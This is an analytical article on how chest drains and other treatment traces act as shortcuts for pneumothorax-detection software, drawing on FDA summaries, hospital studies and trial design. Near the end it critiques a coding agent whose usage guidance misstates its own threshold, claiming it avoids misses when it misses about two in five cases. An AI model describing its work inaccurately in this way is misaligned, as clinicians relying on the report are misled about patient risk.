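A pacemaker is an implanted device that sends electrical pulses to the heart, usually because the heartbeat is too slow. On a chest X-ray it appears as a small metal case with wires leading to the heart. It controls the rhythm but usually does not cure the underlying disorder, so the patient needs check-ups for life.

A pacemaker is good evidence on every film if the target is "this patient has a heart condition", which might be used to choose people for a study or assess risk before an operation. The heart condition remains while the device is in place, unlike a collapsed lung, which can re-expand before the drain is removed. But the pacemaker does not show that the patient needs anything new today, so it would be a poor reason to send an urgent alert.

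A pacemaker is also a poor cue for an enlarged heart, because many people with pacemakers have hearts of normal size. A reader should judge heart size from the heart's outline, but networks may use evidence from elsewhere on the film. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained and tested a network on chest X-rays with a box covering the lungs and heart. It still recognised enlarged hearts better than a simple model (AUROC 0.77) that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. This experiment cannot show whether pacemakers helped, because many other cues remained outside the box.

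Pacemakers are indirectly linked to some target diseases. Alloula and colleagues treated the pacemaker as a spurious attribute in their experiment on pleural effusion, which makes sense if the target is visible fluid. But heart failure is a common cause of pleural effusion, and some people with heart failure have a pacemaker, so the device could help a doctor estimate who is likely to develop fluid later.

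### Marks that do not record treatment

Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, group chest tubes with the ink that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions and the rulers they use to measure them. Ink and rulers are signs that a doctor suspects disease, though, and the patient may still be waiting for a biopsy or an operation. An ink circle is therefore not a reason to move the patient down the queue, as a drain often is. Among the other cases, the closest equivalent to an ink circle is an order for a blood culture.

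Ink would be relevant if the target were "a doctor chose this lesion for closer examination", but by the time the ink is there, the doctor has already made that choice. A tool meant to help with the choice will usually be given images taken before anyone has drawn on the skin.

Lin, Weng and colleagues measured a similar problem in pregnancy ultrasound, where the operator freezes the image, then adds text and calipers, which are markers for measuring distances. The team trained a network to outline organs on marked images, then digitally removed the marks from the test images. For the fetal head, the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline, fell from 0.77 to 0.71. The marks would also be missing if the network ran during a live scan.

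The remedy was simple, because the position of an organ does not depend on the calipers. The team trained a second network on images without marks and ran both networks on recordings of operators adding marks to a frozen image. Although the anatomy had not changed, the first network's outlines of the head before and after marking had an overlap of only 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the second network.

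Traces of a scanner or hospital, such as the metal tokens on the pneumonia films, differ from traces of treatment because they do not depend on the patient's condition. Changing the target from "pneumonia present" to "untreated pneumonia" or "pneumonia that needs hospital care" would not make the tokens relevant to the patient.

### Four questions to ask about a trace

Four questions separate these cases:

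1. Would the trace be there if nobody had suspected or treated a disease? If so, changing the clinical target will not make it relevant.
2. Does it appear before or after the decision that the model should support? If it appears afterwards, it can raise the model's test score without helping anyone decide.
3. Does the patient still need a new step once the trace is there? If the answer varies, neither "treated" nor "untreated" can stand in for urgency.
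4. Could an expert give the right answer with the trace hidden? If not, the model has to recognise the trace.

The answer to the fourth question changes with the target, as the last two columns of the table show.

| Trace | What it records | Is a new step still needed? | A target that makes it relevant | A target for which it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest drain | Current treatment for air or fluid | Sometimes, if the drain fails or air collects elsewhere | Undrained pneumothorax | Visible air |
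| Metal plate | Past surgery | Rarely, once the bone has healed | Any abnormality; failed hardware | New injury |
| Laser scar | Past treatment of the retina | Sometimes, if the disease becomes active again | Stable or active disease after treatment | Lesions visible now |
| Antibiotic or test order | Suspicion or the start of treatment | Yes, but not a first alert | Outcome of treated sepsis | Sepsis that nobody has recognised |
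| Pacemaker | A lasting heart condition | Check-ups, but rarely anything urgent | Known heart disease | Enlarged heart |
| Ink or ruler on skin | Suspicion | Yes, often a biopsy | Lesions that doctors chose to examine | Cancer, judged from the lesion itself |
| Scanner or hospital mark | Where the image came from | The mark gives no information about this | None | Any disease |

Laser scars are the closest match to chest drains. Both show that someone found the disease and treated it, both can remain after the original signs have gone, and either treatment can fail. The main difference is how quickly the patient's condition can change. A treated eye may stay stable for years, so a screening programme can compare it with a reference image from long ago. A drain can block within hours, so a useful comparison would need a very recent film.

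## What should a deployed system be asked to do?

Hospitals can use pneumothorax software for several jobs, and a drain on the film means something different in each.

| Use | What a drain tells the user | Fitting target | Costliest error | Groups to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering the emergency reading queue | Someone has probably found the problem already | New, undrained pneumothorax | Missing a patient nobody knows about | Undrained cases by size; drained films; repeat films |
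| Checking after a procedure | Little, since most of these films have none | Presence, compared with the film before | Missing a small pneumothorax | Small undrained cases; upright and lying patients; films with other tubes |
| Following up a drained patient | Nothing new, since every film has one | Action | Reassuring staff about a failing drain | Working drains; failing drains; re-expanded lungs; air on the other side |
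| Searching past reports for misses | Staff knew of a problem in the chest | Undrained, and absent from the report | Leaving a missed case unflagged | Flagged films; samples of unflagged films and of films excluded for a drain |
| Drafting reports | It is a finding to describe | Presence, with the drain reported separately | A false statement that a radiologist signs | Every combination of air and drain, by side |

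### Ordering the emergency queue

Emergency departments often miss a pneumothorax when the signs are subtle (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*). Moving a film that shows a pneumothorax up the queue helps most if nobody knows about it yet. A university hospital in Tainan, Taiwan, had this condition in its rules before it had any software. From 2015, the technologists who took the X-rays texted the emergency doctors when they saw a new pneumothorax, meaning that no earlier film showed one and the patient had no drain.

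The hospital later added a neural network that sent an alert for every pneumothorax it detected. *Automated Radiology Alert System for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs Improves Efficiency* (Kao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two systems while they ran side by side in September and October 2020. The emergency department took 3,739 eligible films during those months, and 86 showed a pneumothorax.

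| | Technologists | Software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule for sending an alert | New and undrained | Any pneumothorax |
| Alerts sent | 9 | 105 |
| False alerts | 0 | 33 |
| Positive films counted as detected | 22 of 86 (26%) | 72 of 86 (84%) |

To make the comparison fair, the team counted every film in a patient's series as detected if the technologists sent an alert about any one of them, so nine alerts became 22 detections. But the team still counted a miss when a patient arrived with a drain, or with a pneumothorax that an earlier film had shown, even though under their rule the technologists were not supposed to send alerts for these patients. By this count, the technologists missed 36 of the 53 large pneumothoraces. Kao and colleagues suggest that a heavy workload distracted them. Another possible explanation is that many of those patients were already being treated.

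The figures also don't show how many of the software's 72 correct alerts gave the doctors new information. If all 72 did, that would be 69% of its alerts, but if the technologists had caught every new case, it would be at most nine, or 9%. The published precision is 69% either way, because an alert about a known pneumothorax counts as correct.

The mean time from upload to alert fell from 8.45 minutes with the technologists to 0.69 minutes with the software, and the mean time to a finished report fell from 2.81 days to 1.59. The earlier figures cover 2015 to 2019 and the later ones only two months of 2020, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. False alarms were common enough that a radiology resident had to confirm each alert.

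The technologists' rule is a better target for this queue than the undrained target alone, because it also leaves out patients whom doctors have already decided to observe. Software needs access to earlier films to apply the rule. The rule would miss a blocked drain, so a hospital that sends ward films through the same queue would need a separate check for drained patients.

### What the US regulator's summaries show

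The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears software that sorts a reading queue if the company shows that the software is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. The FDA then publishes a summary of the evidence, which Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, republishes along with the rule for this kind of software. The rule requires test data to include enough cases from important subsets, such as those defined by "clinically relevant confounders", to estimate performance in each. Drains fit that description, but the rule does not name them.

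The products differ in the size of pneumothorax they are designed to detect. RADLogics' AIMI-Triage CXR PTX, cleared in 2020, detects moderate to large pneumothoraces. Riverain's product detects those of at least 5 mm, according to Innolitics' *ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax* (2022). Innolitics' *Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Pneumothorax* (2022) describes a product that detects pneumothoraces of any size and has a separate output for tension pneumothorax. The FDA (2025) later cleared a version that detects three more conditions. The FDA summaries for Qure.ai's qXR-PTX-PE and Milvue's SmartChest also specify no minimum size.

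| Product and year of clearance | Pneumothorax detected | Test films | AUROC | Drained films |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIMI-Triage CXR PTX, 2020 | Moderate to large | 300 | 0.967 | Not mentioned |
| Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Pneumothorax, 2022 | Any, plus tension | 949 | 0.979 | Not mentioned; unnamed "clinical confounders" |
| ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax, 2022 | 5 mm or larger | 1,138 | 0.974 | Not mentioned |
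| qXR-PTX-PE, 2023 | Any | 613 | 0.989 | Not named; "presence of hardware" listed without a separate result |
| SmartChest, 2024 | Any | 300 | 0.989 | Not mentioned |
| Annalise Enterprise, 2025 | Any, plus tension | Reused from earlier clearances | 0.984 | Not mentioned |

None of the six summaries states whether the company included or excluded drained films, and none gives a separate result for them. The companies may have tested drained films separately without publishing the results. The broad target is still in use. In July, the FDA (2026) cleared CXRDetectAI for any pneumothorax, after a test on 839 films, 190 of them positive.

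Some of the omissions are hard to explain by a lack of data. Riverain's summary has a table counting ten other findings on its test films, including fractures and pleural effusion. All ten are labels in the CheXpert scheme, but the table omits that scheme's label for support devices. The 2025 Annalise summary lists conditions that may affect the system's results for pleural effusion and two other findings, but none for pneumothorax. Seah and colleagues had already published a separate analysis of undrained films for another of the company's systems.

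An overall AUROC averages over drained and undrained positives, so it puts a lower limit on a product's AUROC for the undrained ones. Suppose the two groups shared the same negatives, 63% of the positives had drains, as in Pedersen and colleagues' test set, and the product ranked every drained positive above every negative. With an overall AUROC of 0.979, the AUROC for undrained positives would then be 0.943. If 80% had drains, it would be 0.895, and for a product that barely exceeded the required overall AUROC of 0.95, it could be as low as 0.75. The share of positives with drains therefore matters a great deal to anyone reading these summaries, and a company could publish it in one line.

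This limit does not help with false alarms on films that show a chest drain but no air around the lung, because such films may be too rare to affect the average much.

Drains could help explain why RADLogics' sensitivity was 97.6% on NIH films but 85.3% on films from PadChest, a collection from outside the United States. Positive films in the NIH's public archive often show drains, which would make them easier for a model that relies on the drain. The two sets may also differ in pneumothorax size or image quality, and the summary does not include enough information to separate these explanations.

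Riverain's training method is more reassuring. The company made its positive training films by digitally inserting an artificial pneumothorax into films that had none. Drains should then be about as common among positives as among negatives, so detecting them would do little to help the network tell the two apart. The summary presents the method as a way to avoid spurious information such as age, gender or ethnicity, but does not mention that it should also work for drains.

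The Annalise products never lower a film's existing priority. If a similar product ignored patients with chest drains, a film showing a blocked drain would keep its existing priority, but other films could move ahead of it in the queue.

### Checking after a procedure

Some procedures, such as putting a catheter into a large central vein, can injure the lung, so staff often take an X-ray afterwards. Even a small pneumothorax on that X-ray matters, because it is new and may grow, particularly if a ventilator is pushing air into the patient's lungs.

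Software for the emergency queue may be poorly suited to this. The Tainan system detected 50 of 53 large pneumothoraces but only 8 of 13 small ones, and its developers had deliberately left small cases out of the training data. *Clinical Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (Hunter, Pierce and colleagues, 2023) gives similar figures from the clearance of GE HealthCare's Critical Care Suite, which found 96.3% of large pneumothoraces and 75% of small ones. If that sensitivity carried over, a clinician relying on the absence of an alert would miss one small pneumothorax in four.

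Few of these patients have a drain, so results from a test set in which many films show drains will overstate how well a model that relies on drains works for them. Many have a newly placed catheter, and a model that responds to tubes in general could raise false alarms on their films. Eight of the 33 false alerts in Tainan involved films with metal implants, chest tubes or central venous catheters. Kao and colleagues do not report how common these objects were on other films, so it is unclear whether the objects caused the errors.

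Removing a drain is also a procedure. The tube no longer appears on the film afterwards, so a model that relies on drains gives a lower score just when staff are checking whether the air has come back.

### Following up a drained patient

A hospital cannot simply switch off alerts for patients with chest drains, as a case described by Hunter and colleagues shows. A 61-year-old man with COVID-19 had a drain on each side of his chest. On his tenth day in hospital, the GE software flagged a routine X-ray. A radiologist found that the pneumothoraces on both sides had grown because air was leaking from the damaged lungs, and surgeons operated two days later. Software designed to flag only pneumothoraces without a drain would not have sent that alert.

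Hunter and colleagues present the case as evidence that the tool can recognise complications of treatment with a chest tube. But the software flags films with a suspected pneumothorax, and nothing in its description suggests that it compares them with earlier ones. The patient's pneumothoraces had been improving for several days before they grew, and the software may well have flagged his films from those days too, though the case report does not say. The team also found its three cases by searching saved examples, so the cases cannot show how often an alert on a film with a chest drain leads to a change in treatment.

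For this use, software should compare each film with the previous one and report whether the amount of air has increased, decreased or stayed about the same. Staff would still have to check whether air is bubbling from the tube and how the patient feels. Less air is usually a good sign, but it should not cancel an alert about the tube's position.

A large trial now under way in Taiwan, described in the protocol *Clinical and Economic Evaluation* (Tsai, Chu and colleagues, 2025), will include many patients of this kind. The trial will test software that looks for pneumothorax and for misplaced breathing and feeding tubes. The team will randomly assign 18 intensive care units at three hospitals either to see the software's results or to work as usual. The software will also analyse films from the units that work as usual, but doctors there will not see the results.

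The main phase runs from January 2026 to December 2027, so the trial has no results yet. The planned primary outcome is death in hospital, which the team hopes to reduce from 28% to 25%. Secondary outcomes include the time taken to detect a pneumothorax and to place a chest drain. The protocol does not exclude patients who already have a drain or list drain status among the data to collect. An alert about a patient who already has a drain cannot speed up the first drain, though it could reveal that the drain is failing or just add work. Counting alerts separately for patients with and without drains would show which group accounts for more of them.

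The trial may also be too small to detect a difference in deaths. The plan calls for 10,900 patients, but patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information than an independent patient would. With the protocol's assumed correlation of 0.01 and about 600 patients per unit, the sample is equivalent to roughly 1,550 independent patients. The chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 28% to 25% would then be about 40%, not the planned 80%. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that many deaths in intensive care are unrelated to chest X-rays, and say they will adjust the primary outcome after a pilot study, perhaps to the time taken to detect a misplaced tube.

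### Finding what past reports missed

The system by Graf and colleagues at IBM Watson Health uses the drain openly. It searches for films that show a pneumothorax nobody reported, and it works in five steps:

1. A network sorts the images by view and keeps only the frontal ones.
2. Another network outlines the lungs, and three more look for a pneumothorax. One classifies the image cropped to the lungs and one outlines the air. The third examines four patches at the top and bottom of each lung, where a small pneumothorax is most likely. The system combines their outputs.
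3. A separate network looks for a chest tube on the full, uncropped film.
4. A text-mining program reads the radiologist's report and marks it positive if it mentions a pneumothorax without denying it.
5. The system flags the film if the image shows a pneumothorax, the image shows no tube and the report is negative.

The system ignores the tube when scoring pneumothorax and uses it only to decide whether to flag the film, because the staff who placed the tube already knew of a pneumothorax or another problem around the lung.

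The team trained the networks that outline a pneumothorax on 8,222 public films from ChestX-ray14 and 6,011 private ones. They trained the pneumothorax and tube classifiers on 25,173 private films, of which 6,597 showed a pneumothorax and 5,742 showed a tube. The labels came from reports, whose sentences people sorted by hand into positive and negative.

The team then ran the system on 20,000 chest X-ray studies and their reports. It flagged 62, and a radiologist confirmed a missed pneumothorax in nine of them (15%). That is about seven reviews for each missed case, much less work than rereading all 20,000 studies. In one confirmed case, the report described fluid around both lungs but did not mention the pneumothorax.

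Nobody reread the studies that the system did not flag, so the number of missed pneumothoraces it overlooked is unknown. Some could be on films it excluded because of a tube. A patient with a drain for fluid on the right might have an unreported pneumothorax on the left. The system would also overlook a second pneumothorax if the report mentioned only the first. If the tube detector mistook a wire for a drain, the system would exclude a missed pneumothorax in an untreated patient, the kind of case the search is meant to find. Rereading a random sample of the excluded films would show how common these misses are.

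The intended use also affects which version of the detector a developer should prefer. Adding the network that examines patches raised the overall AUROC from 0.952 to 0.958 but lowered it on undrained films from 0.953 to 0.948. The figures for undrained films are the relevant ones, because the system flags only those films. With 39 undrained positives, though, the difference is far too small to settle the choice, and a developer would need more undrained cases.

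### Drafting reports

A program that drafts radiology reports has to describe both the lung and any chest drain. For a treated patient, a good draft might state that the drain is in position and that the lung has re-expanded. A program that ignored drains could not report the drain's position.

Old reports may still name the disease after treatment has worked, so a drafting program that learns from them could write "pneumothorax" whenever it detects a drain, even if no air remains. It could also leave out a pneumothorax on a film with no drain. A busy radiologist may sign either draft. Comparing drafts with the original reports would not reliably expose these errors, because the reports reflect the same habits. Developers should instead have radiologists reread the films, and check separately whether each draft is right about the air, the drain and the side.

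Graf and colleagues' method could serve as a safety check by comparing the draft with the output of an image classifier before anyone signs it. The classifier should be independent of the drafting program. If both rely on the same network, they may miss the same pneumothorax, and the comparison would not reveal the error.

### Writing down the limits, and enforcing them

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* provides an unusually clear example of a scope statement. After the coding agent built the classifier that ignores drains, it wrote guidance for users. The guidance describes the model as "not validated for patients with a chest drain already in place" and lists its sensitivity in that group as 55%. It also rules out using the model to decide whether to insert a drain, to read children's X-rays or to replace CT for small or complex cases. The six clearance summaries contain less information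 about drains.

Other parts of the same guidance make misuse likely. It recommends the model for rapid triage in emergency departments and intensive care, and lists long-term follow-up as a use. Intensive care patients often have drains, but the condition that no drain is in place yet appears only in the entry for X-rays after a procedure. A hospital could follow the recommended uses and still run the model on many patients the guidance excludes.

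The choice of threshold has a similar problem. The guidance says the default favours specificity, with about 60% sensitivity and 84% specificity, "because a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false positive". But that is a reason to choose a lower threshold, which would miss fewer cases. A clinician who reads only the explanation could think the model is tuned to avoid misses, when it misses about two in five pneumothoraces.

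In another example from the same study, the threshold suits the use better. A clinician asked for a second reader that would look for a pneumothorax at the top of the lungs without raising many alerts. The agent offered a standard setting and a quieter one, whose purpose is clear to the user. On films from Aachen, the quieter setting reduced false alerts from 2.59% to 0.71% of normal lung tops. Each patient has two lung tops, so up to 1.4% of normal films could still get a false alert.

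A written limit could fail because hospital software usually receives every chest film automatically, and a doctor looking at a score may never have read the guidance. Suppose the model processes drained films at the invented hospital, where 40% show a pneumothorax, and its specificity on them is the 84% reported overall. With 55% sensitivity, 26% of the drained films it classified as negative would still show a pneumothorax, so a doctor who took a negative result as a sign that the drain had worked would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

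The developers trained a drain detector to build the model, and they could also use that detector to enforce the limit. When the detector finds a drain, the software could replace the usual result with a notice that the model has not been validated for films with drains. The software should show this notice rather than silently drop the film, so that a radiologist can catch a false detection. Three of the six clinicians who tried the coding agent said models built this way would need extensive external testing before clinical use.

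### What to report before use

A hospital choosing pneumothorax software needs at least the following from the developer:

- **The use and the target.** The developer should state the smallest pneumothorax that counts as positive, whether a drained film can be positive, and whether an alert about a known case counts as a success.
- **The make-up of the test set.** This means the number of films with and without a drain, among both positives and negatives, and who or what labelled the drains. If a model did the labelling, its error rate on films without a pneumothorax should be included.
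- **Results at the threshold the hospital will use.** Sensitivity and false alarm rates should appear separately for drained and undrained films, with margins of error. Rudolph and colleagues provide a useful pattern, since their benchmark separates results by the size of the pneumothorax as well as by the presence of a tube.
- **The number of alerts per 1,000 films, divided into new cases, known cases and false alarms.** For follow-up, known cases should be split again into those that needed a new step and those that did not.
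- **What the software does when it detects a drain.** It might send the usual alert, withhold it, or show a warning, and the developer should give the error rate of the drain detector behind that choice.

These breakdowns require larger test sets than some companies have used. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs about 140 undrained positives. If 63% of positives have drains, the developer would have to collect about 370 positive films. A test set of 300 films, half of them positive, would contain only about 55 undrained positives, and the margin of error would be about 8 points.

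Results from one hospital may not hold at another. On undrained films, the clinician-led model had an AUROC of 0.861 on SIIM-ACR, 0.898 on films from Nagoya and 0.963 on VinDr-CXR, another public collection. A hospital can check how well the software works on its own films by running it in the background for a few months, with its output hidden from staff, while radiologists record whether each alert concerned a new pneumothorax, a known one or none at all. They should also reread a sample of the films that triggered no alert, including some with drains, to find any pneumothoraces the software missed.
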